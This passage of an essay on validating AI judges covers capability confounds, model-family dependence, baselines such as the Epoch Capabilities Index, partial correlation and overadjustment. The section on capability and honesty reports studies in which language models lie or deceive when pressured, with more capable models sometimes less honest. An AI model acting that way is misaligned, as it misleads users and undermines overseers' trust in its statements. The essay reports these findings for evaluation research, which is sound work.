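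Using models with a narrower range of capability widens the gap between the judges' true correlations, but a small sample may still be unable to distinguish them. With 20 models and a capability standard deviation of 0.3, the interval around judge A's correlation of 0.28 runs from −0.19 to 0.64, which includes judge B's 0.62.

### Models of one family are not separate data points

All these intervals assume that the models are independent, but they usually aren't. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines a model family as models that share central parts of their training recipe, such as the architecture or the data. Models in a family tend to have similar capability, writing habits and weak spots. If a judge gives one of them a higher score for its tidy formatting, it will probably do the same for the others.

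The same problem arises when biologists compare species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, imagines a researcher who plots brain size against body size for eight species that form four pairs of close relatives. The eight points carry about as much information as four. In a worse case, 40 species form two groups of 20. Within each group, brain and body size are unrelated, but the groups have different averages, and a straight line can always be drawn through two averages. A standard test that treats the species as independent finds a significant relationship, although there are "more nearly 3 than 40" independent points. Felsenstein adds that rank correlations barely help, and that picking species at random doesn't help because the sample would still come from the same two groups.

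If relatives correlate at k on both the judge's scores and the outcome, a simple estimate of the effective number of models is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × k²)

where n is the number of models and m is the number in each family. For eight species in near-identical pairs, this gives four, as Felsenstein says. For 20 models in five families of four, with k = 0.8, it gives about 7. The interval around 0.81 then stretches from 0.13 to 0.97, which rules out very little. (The normal approximation is rough with so few points, so the exact ends shouldn't be taken too seriously.)

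*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compared 20 trained variants of one model family and found that the results of any two, matched item by item, correlated at 0.85 to 0.94. The paper notes that its 190 pairs aren't 190 independent observations, since each variant appears in 19 of them. These correlations are across test items, so they can't be used directly as values of k, but they suggest that k can be high.

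A single model can create a pattern. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for structure in the answers of 24 models that their overall skill did not explain. The largest effect was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. A stricter scoring rule removed much of the effect of guessing, and the marginal excess that remained traced to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

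Counting companies instead of models would help, but models from different companies can still be related, because developers often train models on the outputs of other models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that a model trained this way often keeps recognizable traces of the model it learned from. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a provider or an architecture, but also when they are more accurate.

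*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. Those figures exaggerate how similar the models are. Each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even unrelated forecasts would have correlated errors. Shared habits distort a correlation across models only when some models in the panel have them and others don't, because a habit that every model shares equally raises or lowers all their scores together.

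Felsenstein's solution is to compare close relatives. The difference between two sister species reflects only what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between another pair of sisters. With a full family tree, n species yield n − 1 independent comparisons. For language models, one could check whether, of two sibling models, the one with the higher judge score also has the better outcome. But this requires knowing the family tree, and König and colleagues note that developers routinely keep training details secret.

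Statisticians can also estimate the relationship between families separately from the relationship within them, but the estimates are much less precise. *Computational Typology* (2025) did this for two grammatical features across the world's languages, which inherit traits from common ancestors much as species do. The estimated correlation within families was 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. Pooling all the data gives a more precise estimate, but König and colleagues warn that effects can differ between model families. If they do, the pooled estimate is an average that may not apply to the family a developer cares about.

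### When capability and honesty are linked

In the toy model, capability and honesty are independent. This assumption is convenient but unlikely to be exactly true, and the two could be positively or negatively correlated.

Capability might lower honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks models what they believe and then pressures them to say something else. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to get more facts right but to be less honest, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between computing power and honesty. If C and Q correlate at −0.6 in the toy model, with the coefficients and the noise unchanged, judge A's correlation with the votes falls only from 0.81 to 0.79. The correlation for the perfect measure of honesty falls from 0.30 to −0.29, so the standard check would reject a perfect honesty judge for having the wrong sign. Voters in this example still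 prefer the more honest of two equally capable models, but the honest models are now mostly the less capable ones, and capability affects the votes more than honesty does.

Capability might also produce honesty, for instance if a stronger model is better at noticing that it is about to mislead someone. If capability and honesty correlate at +0.6, the perfect measure of honesty correlates with the votes at 0.73. Judge A, which still responds only to capability, correlates with honesty at 0.54. That makes it a fairly useful guide to which models are honest, even though its score would not change if someone edited a true answer into a lie. Because capability is partly a cause of honesty here, removing its influence from the data would also remove some of the real variation in honesty.

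The evidence on which case holds is mixed. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which tested for deception on harmless prompts, found that larger and newer models tended to deceive less. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4.1, which scored higher than GPT-4o on one of the two deception measures. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that scale tended to make open models more accurate but not consistently more honest under pressure. It also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest 69% of the time with extended reasoning and 74% without it, whereas *Think Before You Lie* (2026) argues that reasoning makes models more honest. These studies measure different kinds of honesty, and capability may well relate differently to resisting pressure to lie than to not deceiving anyone unprompted.

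### When the relationships are curved

The toy model also assumed linear relationships, but real ones are often nonlinear. For example, Ruan and colleagues modeled benchmark performance as an S-shaped function of scale, and König and colleagues discuss abilities that appear only above some threshold.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined judges that grade other models' answers against their own. Such a judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong, so it underrates models more accurate than itself. Its scores may therefore level off among the most accurate models in the panel, even as accuracy keeps rising across them.

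The product rule can fail when the relationship between capability and scores isn't a straight line. Take an extreme case in which the judge and the voters both respond only to whether a model is above or below average in capability. They always agree, so their correlation is 1. If capability follows a bell curve, each correlates with it at only about 0.80, because a two-valued score can't follow a continuous one exactly. The product rule would predict a correlation of 0.64, and someone who trusted it would credit the remaining 0.36 to honesty, even though capability produced the whole correlation.

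## How well predictors without a judge match the same outcomes

Suppose an honesty judge's scores for a set of models correlate with human votes at 0.81, and the models' release dates correlate with the same votes at 0.85. A release date doesn't measure honesty, yet it matches the votes more closely than the judge's scores do, so the 0.81 correlation is not good evidence that the judge measures honesty.

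A judge-free predictor is a number that predicts an outcome without using a judge to score the target quality. Examples are a model's release date, its price, and its capability index, a single score that summarizes its results on many benchmarks. A judge's correlation with an outcome is hard to interpret without a judge-free predictor's correlation with the same outcome across the same models.

The judge and the baseline have to be tested on the same models because both correlations depend on which models are included. In the toy model, judge A's correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.94 as the spread of capability grew, and a capability index's correlation would have risen too. A baseline taken from a study of other models could make the same judge look excellent or useless.

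A judge that only ties the baseline may still detect something beyond capability, but its correlation alone is no evidence that it does. In the toy model, judge B responds to honesty, yet it and a perfect measure of capability both correlate with the votes at 0.90. Combining the two raises the correlation to 0.92, while adding judge A to the capability measure doesn't raise it at all.

### Capability indexes and human votes

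The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's attempt to put many models on one scale. Epoch AI estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, because models were tested on different sets of benchmarks and averaging would inflate the scores of those tested on easy ones. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic papers trail the best ones available. To check that the index ranks models sensibly, they compared it with Chatbot Arena ratings for the 53 models that had both. The correlation was 0.934, with a 95% interval from 0.889 to 0.962, and the rank correlation was 0.918. (The interval treats the models as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.)

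Gringras and Salahshoor saw the 0.934 correlation between the ECI and Arena ratings as support for the index, but it is also the baseline for anyone validating a judge against those ratings. An honesty judge that correlated with the ECI at 0.9, and had nothing else in common with the voters, would still correlate with the ratings at about 0.9 × 0.934 = 0.84.

The ECI's correlation of 0.934 with the ratings also limits how well a judge of anything other than capability could match them. The ECI accounts for 87% of the variance in the ratings (0.934²), leaving 13%. If honesty were unrelated to the ECI across these models, even a perfect honesty judge could not correlate with the ratings above √0.13, or about 0.36. If a developer required a correlation of 0.8, a judge could meet it only by tracking capability.

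Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale from 4,605 benchmark scores of 782 models, in order to estimate how fast AI is getting cheaper at a given level of capability. The scale assumes that

ln(score / (1 − score)) = a × (θ − d) + noise

where θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit more capable should score 73%.

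Zhu then checked the scale against three things outside it:

| Compared with | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 757 | 0.880 |
| Position on the Arena leaderboard (1 is best) | 69 | −0.700 |
| ECI | 504 | 0.930 |

All three have the expected sign and are fairly strong, but Zhu calls this the least informative part of the validation, because "almost any competent capability measure would pass these checks." We therefore learn little about a particular judge when it passes them. Developers who validate a judge across a wide range of models are often using checks of this kind.

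The scale also failed a stricter check. For five benchmarks with question-by-question records, Zhu estimated each model's ability from that benchmark alone and compared it with the overall scale. The median rank correlation was 0.728, but for chess puzzles it was 0.098. The scale is therefore almost useless for predicting how well models solve chess puzzles, even though it closely follows release dates and the ECI.

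The Arena correlations in the two papers, 0.934 and 0.700 in absolute value, also show why a baseline should be computed on the same panel of models as the judge. The choice of models is the most likely explanation for the gap, since the two scales agree well overall. Using ranks instead of ratings doesn't explain it, because Gringras and Salahshoor's rank correlation was 0.918. A judge with a correlation of 0.85 would fall below the baseline in one panel and well above it in the other.

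### When a correlation with capability is support

Some researchers cite a high correlation with capability as evidence for their measure. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested how well 24 language models forecast events in simulated worlds. They ran a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic simulation up to some point, gave each model a written report on the situation, and asked what would happen next. Then they replayed the simulation from that point, usually 1,000 times with different random seeds. If a fire broke out in 300 of 1,000 replays, its true probability was about 0.3, and a forecast of 0.5 would get a penalty of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

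Without an AI judge, a model can't gain anything by writing persuasively, but the same question of validity applies. Lee and colleagues combined nine scores into one number per model, and that number correlated with the ECI at 0.86. They argue that the scores should correlate with broad measures of capability if they measure skill.

Checking whether scores on a forecasting test rise with general capability seems reasonable, though limited. Forecasting takes reading, arithmetic and general knowledge, so a test on which strong models did no better than weak ones would probably be a bad test. A test can also fail this check. On one set of questions about the strategy game, the correlation with the ECI was only 0.18. No model beat a simple forecast based on how often similar events happened in other games, and the models' forecasts barely followed the true probabilities.

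A correlation of 0.86 is about as likely if the score measures general capability as if it measures forecasting skill, so general capability remains a confound for any claim that the score measures forecasting specifically. The correlation is, however, strong evidence that the score is not mostly noise.

Correlation with general capability is weaker evidence for an honesty judge than for a forecasting judge. We have good reason to expect more capable models to forecast better, but no comparable reason to expect them to be more honest, and in the MASK data they tended to be less honest. If an honesty judge's scores correlate with capability, that shows little more than that the scores aren't random.

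Lee and colleagues compared their score with three leaderboards of real-world forecasting and, as a baseline, reported the ECI's correlation with each leaderboard on the same models. The leaderboards are FutureEval, which the forecasting site Metaculus runs; Prophet Arena, which uses events from a prediction market; and ForecastBench, which has questions about real events that have not yet happened.

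| Leaderboard | Models | Rank correlation with ForecastBench-Sim | Rank correlation with the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

The 0.90 in the first row looks much less impressive as evidence that skill in simulated worlds carries over to the real one when compared with 0.89. In the last row, an index built from general benchmarks predicted real forecasting better than a test of forecasting did, although with only 17 models this could be chance.

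Lee and colleagues also calculated partial correlations, adjusting for the ECI. These were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and all three 95% intervals include zero. They conclude that the results are consistent with the score capturing some forecasting ability beyond general capability, but the results are also consistent with it capturing none.

Models that did well in one of the benchmark's simulators tended to do well in the others, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.82. Adjusting for the ECI reduced these correlations too, to between 0.14 and 0.43, and every interval included zero. Most of the agreement between the three very different simulations therefore reflected the models' general capability, so it is weak evidence that the simulations measure the same specific skill.

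### A case where judges did much better

The baseline doesn't always match the outcomes better than the judges do. In *Auto-Arena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had pairs of language models debate questions written by a separate model. The debaters criticized each other's answers and asked each other follow-ups. A committee of five other models then discussed each debate and voted on the winner.

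Zhao and colleagues compared the resulting ranking, and the rankings from six existing benchmarks, with Chatbot Arena. Three of the six benchmarks use fixed answers, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). The other three use an AI judge. The researchers started with nine models and later added six newer ones.

| Benchmark | Uses an AI judge | Rank correlation with Arena, first table (9 models) | Second table (15 models) |
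|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | No | −0.15 | 0.33 |
| GPQA | No | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| MMLU | No | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | Yes | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| MT-Bench | Yes | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Arena-Hard | Yes | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Auto-Arena | Yes | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the first table, every method with a judge beats every method without one by a wide margin. If judges only tracked capability, and MMLU and GPQA measured capability well, this gap shouldn't appear.

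How much can nine models show, though? With no ties, the rank correlation for nine models is

1 − D / 120

where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Imagine a benchmark that puts eight of the models in perfect order but places the best one last. That model is 8 places off and each of the others is 1 place off, so D is 64 + 8 = 72 and the correlation is 0.40. One badly misplaced model is enough to produce a figure close to GPQA's. If the misplaced model is only 7 places off, the correlation is 0.53, close to MMLU's.

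The usual approximation gives 95% intervals of −0.16 to 0.89 for MMLU and 0.65 to 0.98 for Auto-Arena, which overlap a great deal. Comparing the two on the same models would be more sensitive than comparing their intervals, but nine models is still a very small sample.

The rows also may not cover the same models. D is always even when there are no ties, so nine models can't produce the values reported for AlpacaEval (0.8214), MT-Bench (0.8286) and Arena-Hard (0.8571). Six models can produce the MT-Bench value, and seven can produce the other two. Those rows apparently leave out some models, perhaps because the benchmarks had no published scores for them.

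The second table, which adds six models, gives further reason for caution. Arena-Hard's correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 and GPQA's rose from 0.37 to 0.63, so GPQA, which has no judge, overtook Arena-Hard, which has one. Changes this large suggest that the correlations depend heavily on a few models or on how the tables handle missing scores. However, Auto-Arena and MT-Bench stayed well ahead of the three benchmarks without judges, which is evidence that their advantage isn't purely an accident of the first nine models.

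On the same nine models, Auto-Arena's correlation fell from 0.917 to 0.867 without the debates, and Zhao and colleagues say this proves the debates effective. But swapping two neighbors in Auto-Arena's ranking would change the correlation by the same amount if those two models were three places apart in the human ranking.

Still, some of the gap between judges and fixed-answer tests is probably real. Two plausible reasons for it also explain how the ECI's 0.934 and MMLU's 0.56 can both be correct. The first nine models all came from the top 30 on Chatbot Arena, so they span a narrower range of capability than a panel that includes very weak models. A single benchmark is also a noisier measure of capability than an index built from dozens.

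The other reason is that judges and voters do similar jobs. Both read open-ended answers and pick the better one, so they can reward the same things, whether real helpfulness or just tidy formatting. Multiple-choice tests like MMLU measure neither. The judges in these benchmarks are also meant to measure only overall quality, which is roughly what Arena voters are asked to assess.

Even if the honesty judge predicts votes better than both MMLU and the ECI, this might be because any judge that reads the answers would, whatever criterion is in its prompt. A harder baseline is a generic judge asked only which answer is better. It doesn't measure honesty, so it still counts as a predictor without a judge of the target quality. If it predicts the votes as well as the honesty judge does, including "honesty" in the prompt has added nothing to the prediction.

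### Price as a baseline

A model's price is the easiest baseline to look up, but it can predict outcomes very poorly. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) asked ten models to manage simulated bank call centers. Each model read management reports and chose a plan, such as moving staff to the evening shift or installing an AI voice agent. A simulator then replayed the same calls with and without the plan. *RehearsalBench* scored each plan by its savings as a percentage of the total cost of changing nothing.

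GPT-6 Astra's plans saved the most on average, 6.8%, at an API cost of $14.00 per run. GPT-6.1 Sol saved 6.5% for $2.47, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saved 5.3% for $0.46. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about as much as Sol but saved nothing on average, mostly because it usually left operations unchanged. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most expensive model and ranked fourth in savings.

Comparing the scores with price is sensible, because if prices had ranked the models in the same order, a manager could have skipped the benchmark. They didn't, so the scores contain information that prices lack. But price is a fairly weak baseline, because developers set prices for commercial reasons and the cost of a run also depends on how much text the model generates. A score that predicts outcomes better than price could still closely track the ECI.

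The models also forecast the effects of a fixed list of changes, which gives a second score. If both scores reflected only general strength, they should rank the models the same way, but the rankings differ somewhat. GPT-6 Luna's plans saved just 0.7%, but its forecasts were about as good as those of Claude Haiku 5.5, whose plans did far better. Luna tended to choose plans that cost more than they saved, which forecasting accuracy doesn't reveal.

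Siddiqui and Perera then compared the forecast ranking with a ranking of the same models by how well they predicted the effects of 33 real organizational changes. The two rankings matched closely. The value of that match depends on how closely existing rankings, such as those by price or Arena position, match the ranking from the 33 changes.

They also suggest that part of the match comes from how well the models estimate their own uncertainty. Each forecast included a range meant to contain the true effect 80% of the time. In the simulated banks, the penalty for a range that missed was ten times the size of the miss. Habitually overconfident models would score badly even if their best guesses were good. If they were overconfident about real companies as well, the two rankings could agree for that reason, even if the models weren't equally good at predicting effects in call centers and real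 companies. Calibration is useful, but it's a narrower skill than predicting what a change will do.

### If prediction is all that matters

Someone might reply that this matters little to a person who only wants to predict the outcome. A company choosing which new model to release may want to know which will get the most votes. If the judge's scores have predicted votes in the past, the company may have no reason to care whether they did so through honesty, capability or formatting. Weather forecasters likewise used barometers long before anyone had a good theory of storms.

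I think this reply is correct for some uses, but it doesn't show that the judge measures honesty. It replaces that claim with the claim that the judge predicts outcomes, which needs a baseline even more. When only prediction matters, the best choice is the predictor that performs best for the money. In the toy model, a company that cared only about predicting votes should prefer a perfect capability index, at 0.90, to judge A, at 0.81.

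A judge that reads a model's answers could still be cheaper and more accurate than the ECI. A company may have twenty variants of one model, none with an ECI score, and running dozens of benchmarks on each would be expensive. The ECI can also be misleading for specialized models. Gringras and Salahshoor note that a model trained for medicine or law may get a low ECI score even if it is very good in its own field.

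The more serious problem is that correlations measured on past models may not hold for new ones. Suppose the company changes a model so that its capability rises by 0.5 and its honesty falls by 2, in the units of the toy model. Judge A's average score rises by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The votes change by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.15, so users like the new model less. Judge A predicted votes well across the original panel, but it gets the direction of this change wrong.

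Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A change can improve a stand-in measure that correlates positively with the outcome, yet make the outcome worse. Like judge A, a capability index works well as long as new models resemble the old ones, but it fails when honesty changes separately from capability, which is when a developer would most want an honesty judge.

### Checking whether the relation carries over

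A developer can test whether a relation found in earlier models still holds for each new model, instead of assuming it does. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a procedure for this. It requires a trusted source of labels, such as expert graders, that is too expensive to use on everything.

The first step is calibration. The judge scores all the answers from an existing system, and the trusted source labels a small share of them. The developer then estimates the average label for each judge score, under the rule that a higher score can never predict a lower label. Suppose the judge gives equal numbers of answers a 6, a 7 and an 8, and their average labels are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.70. The dip at 7 breaks the rule, so the method pools the 6s and 7s and predicts 0.475 for both. A new system whose answers are half 7s and half 8s then gets a predicted average label of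 about 0.59. The calibration can also account for other features, such as answer length, in case the judge overrates long answers.

The second step is an audit, in which the developer gets trusted labels for a small sample of the new system's answers and averages the differences between the labels and the predictions. If the average is close to zero, the old calibration still works for this system. Otherwise, the developer should recalibrate or decline to state how good the system is.

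The data points here are labeled answers rather than models, so a developer can audit a single new model. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 across answers, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.03, which is small enough to detect an average error of 0.1 quite reliably.

Landesberg and Narayan tested the procedure on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five "policies" (combinations of a model and its instructions). With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, it ordered 99% of policy pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything. Treating the judge's raw scores as labels produced 95% intervals that never contained the true value in 50 repetitions.

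The calibration held for a copy of the original policy, a more expensive model and a policy with a different prompt, but not for an adversarial policy designed to be unhelpful. For that policy, the true labels averaged 0.31 lower than predicted, and the audit detected the gap. One likely explanation is that the judge's scores depend partly on features that usually accompany helpful answers, such as fluency, and the unhelpful policy kept some of them.

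A correlation across the five policies might well not have shown this error, because a policy can be overrated by 0.31 and still come last, which leaves the ranking correct. The error may be harmless to a developer who only wants to pick the best policy, but it matters a lot to one who needs to know whether a policy is good enough to release.

Zhu found signs that some models had been trained on the questions in six of the benchmarks that linked older and newer models on the capability scale. Removing those benchmarks left the ranking of 496 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it lowered one of Zhu's estimates of how fast the price of a given AI capability was falling, from about 59% a year to about 32%. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the estimate dropped by less, and the change could have been due to chance. The price estimate depends on the distances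 between models, which can change even when their order stays the same.

The trusted labels in Landesberg and Narayan's experiment came from GPT-5 rather than from people. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover GPT-5's verdicts cheaply, but it doesn't test how well the procedure recovers human verdicts.

The audit also tests only whether the predictions are right on average. An honesty judge would pass if it overrated a model's confident falsehoods and underrated its hesitant truths by the same amount, but a developer who used it to find that model's dishonest answers would pick many of the wrong ones.

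## Adjusting for capability statistically

A baseline shows how well capability predicts the votes without a judge. A developer can also estimate how well a particular judge's scores would correlate with the votes if all the models were equally capable. To do this, the developer chooses a capability index, correlates the judge's scores with it, and calculates how much of the judge's correlation with the votes remains after adjusting for the index.

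### Correlating the scores with an index

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on capability benchmarks. They used each model's score on the first principal component, which explained about 71% of the variance, as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each of a large set of safety benchmarks, with every safety scale oriented so that higher meant safer.

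| Benchmark | What a high score means | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Holds a good conversation, according to an AI judge | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins human votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks that try to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
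| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

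If capability were the only link between the MT-Bench judge's scores and the Arena voters' scores, the two would correlate at roughly 0.79 × 0.62 = 0.49 across these models.

Ren and colleagues read a benchmark's high correlation with capability as a sign that it probably measures capability instead of a separate safety property. I think that goes too far, because a valid test of a skill that improves with capability would show the same correlation. They also tested a very wide range of models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and a wide range raises correlations. But some of their practical advice holds either way. If a property improves whenever models get stronger, safety researchers can probably do more good by working on something else.

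### Partial correlation

The third step is to predict each model's judge score and outcome from its capability index, then subtract each prediction from the actual value. The two remainders measure how far the model's score and outcome are above or below what is usual for its capability. The correlation between these remainders across models is the partial correlation.

With one index there is a shortcut. If r is the judge's correlation with the outcome, a is the judge's correlation with the index, and b is the outcome's correlation with the index, then

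partial correlation = (r − a × b) / √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

The numerator subtracts the correlation that capability alone would produce under the product rule. The denominator rescales the result, because the remainders vary less than the original scores.

In the toy model, judge A responds only to capability and judge B also responds to honesty. Both correlate with capability at 0.9, and so do the votes. If the index measures capability perfectly, the partial correlations are

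judge A: (0.81 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0

judge B: (0.90 − 0.81) / 0.19 = 0.47

This is the result a developer would hope for. The adjustment also raises the perfect honesty measure's correlation with the votes, from a raw correlation of 0.30 to a partial correlation of 0.69, the highest of the three. When capability and honesty correlate at −0.6, the measure's correlation with the votes rises from −0.29 to +0.60 after adjustment.

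A partial correlation is no more precise than an ordinary one. With 20 independent models, the 95% confidence interval around judge B's partial correlation of 0.47 runs from 0.02 to 0.76. A developer would need about 34 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size.

### What a judge adds to a prediction

A developer can address much the same question by predicting the votes from the index alone, then from the index and the judge together, and seeing how much better the second prediction is.

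In the toy model, a perfect index explains 81% of the variance in the votes, and adding judge B raises this to about 85%. This gain of 4 points and judge B's partial correlation of 0.47 describe the same contribution on different scales. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that the square of a partial correlation is a share of the variance that remains after the adjustment, while the square of a semipartial correlation is a share of the total. Judge B explains 22% (0.47 squared) of the remaining 19%, which is about 4% of the total.

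The share of the remainder better shows whether the judge responds to anything besides capability. A company that only wants to predict votes will care more about the share of the total, since it shows whether running the judge is worth the money.

Adding any predictor, even a column of random numbers, improves the fit on the models used to estimate it. With 20 models and this index, random numbers would raise the explained variance by about 1 percentage point on average. So it's better to compare the two predictions on models that were left out of the fit.

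### When the index is imperfect

The calculations so far assume that the index measures capability exactly, which no real index does. Suppose it correlates with true capability at 0.9. Then judge A's scores and the votes each correlate with the index at only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and judge A's partial correlation becomes

(0.81 − 0.81²) / (1 − 0.81²) = 0.154 / 0.344 = 0.45

Judge A still can't detect honesty at all. The adjustment removes only the part of capability that the index captures, and the rest still moves the judge's scores and the votes in the same direction. A developer who saw 0.45 here could easily mistake judge A for judge B, which had 0.47 with a perfect index.

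| Index's correlation with true capability | Judge A | Judge B | Perfect measure of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| No index | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

With a capability index at 0.8, judge A again beats the perfect measure of honesty. Comparing judges by their added predictive value fails in the same way. Judge A adds about 7 points of explained variance when used alongside the index at 0.9, which is more than judge B adds alongside a perfect index.

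Two real capability indexes, Zhu's capability scale and the Epoch Capabilities Index, correlated at 0.93 across 504 models. If they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, each correlates with true capability at √0.93, or about 0.96, and Judge A's partial correlation would be 0.23. If they share some errors, for instance because they use some of the same benchmarks, their correlations with true capability are below 0.96.

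Psychologists have long known about this problem. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* (Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre, 2020) restates a formula from a 1965 paper by Daniel Kahneman that gives the partial correlation for a control of any reliability. Here, reliability is the share of the index's variance that reflects true capability. It equals the square of the correlation between the index and true capability, so an index with a correlation of 0.9 has a reliability of 0.81.

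*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and they correlated at 0.49 over 120 days. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. But adjusting instead for people's simulated ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a highly significant partial correlation of 0.33. The false finding appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

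Adding models to the panel makes a false finding more likely, because the estimate becomes more precise but stays biased. With the index at 0.9, judge A's partial correlation would be statistically significant about half the time with 20 models, about 90% of the time with 50, and almost always with 100.

### Correcting for the index's errors

A developer who knows the index's reliability can correct the partial correlation by dividing a × b, a² and b² in the formula by that reliability. With the right value, 0.81, judge A's partial correlation goes back to 0 and judge B's to 0.47. Usually nobody knows the reliability exactly, so Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis with a range of assumed values.

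| Assumed reliability of the index | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 0.81 (correct) | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | −0.52 | 0.20 |

The results depend heavily on the assumed reliability. At 0.70, the formula gives judge A a correlation of about −2, which is impossible, so the true reliability must be higher unless sampling error has distorted the other correlations. Judge A's value changes sign within the table, while judge B's stays positive throughout.

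Sorjonen and colleagues calculate how reliable the control would have to be for the finding to hold. Their formula uses the lower end of the 95% interval for the judge's adjusted effect. For a panel of 50 models with the toy model's correlations and the index at 0.9, judge B's result holds if the index's reliability is above about 0.79, while judge A's requires a reliability above 0.91. The real value is 0.81, so the test correctly accepts B, though narrowly, and rejects A. I think developers should report this minimum so that readers can compare it with their own estimate of the index's reliability.

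Even with a perfectly reliable capability index, a linear adjustment can fail to remove the effect of capability if the index's relation to the scores is curved. For example, suppose a judge and the voters both score models only by whether they are above or below average in capability. Their scores are identical, so the residuals after adjustment are identical too, and the partial correlation is 1 even though capability alone determines both sets of scores.

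Real results can also depend on the shape of the adjustment. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports a partial rank correlation between how differently two models seem to produce their answers and how often they fail together. The correlation was −0.077 with a linear adjustment for capability, and the interval included zero. It was −0.140 with a quadratic adjustment and −0.148 with an adjustment by ranks, and both intervals excluded zero.

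### Adjusting away part of the target quality

An imperfect index removes too little. The opposite mistake is to remove capability when it is part of what the judge should measure.

Suppose that a judge of factual accuracy and the voters both respond only to accuracy, each with a coefficient of 0.9, and that accuracy correlates with capability at 0.9. The judge then correlates with the votes at 0.81, entirely because it measures accuracy well. By the product rule, the judge and the votes also each correlate with capability at 0.81. Controlling for capability therefore lowers the correlation between the judge and the votes to 0.45, even if the index measures capability perfectly.

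Those are exactly the correlations that judge A had with the imperfect index. In one case the judge is valid and capability is a major source of the quality it measures, while in the other the judge is useless for its stated purpose and the index is noisy. No calculation from these three correlations can distinguish the two cases, so a developer needs some other reason to think that the quality does or doesn't depend on capability. A strong dependence is almost certain for factual accuracy but not for honesty, where the studies conflict.

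Whether to adjust for capability also depends on what the developer claims. If the claim is that the judge measures accuracy, then detecting differences in accuracy that come from capability should count in the judge's favor. Adjusting is appropriate if the claim is that the judge can tell which of two equally capable models is more accurate.

Epidemiologists call this kind of mistake overadjustment and often assume it makes effects look smaller. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also enlarge or reverse them. In the paper's simulation, women with more education had a breast cancer risk 2 percentage points higher than other women. Adjusting for smoking increased the difference to 13 points. Education made women less likely to smoke, and smoking raised the risk, so the adjustment removed this protective effect of education from the estimate.

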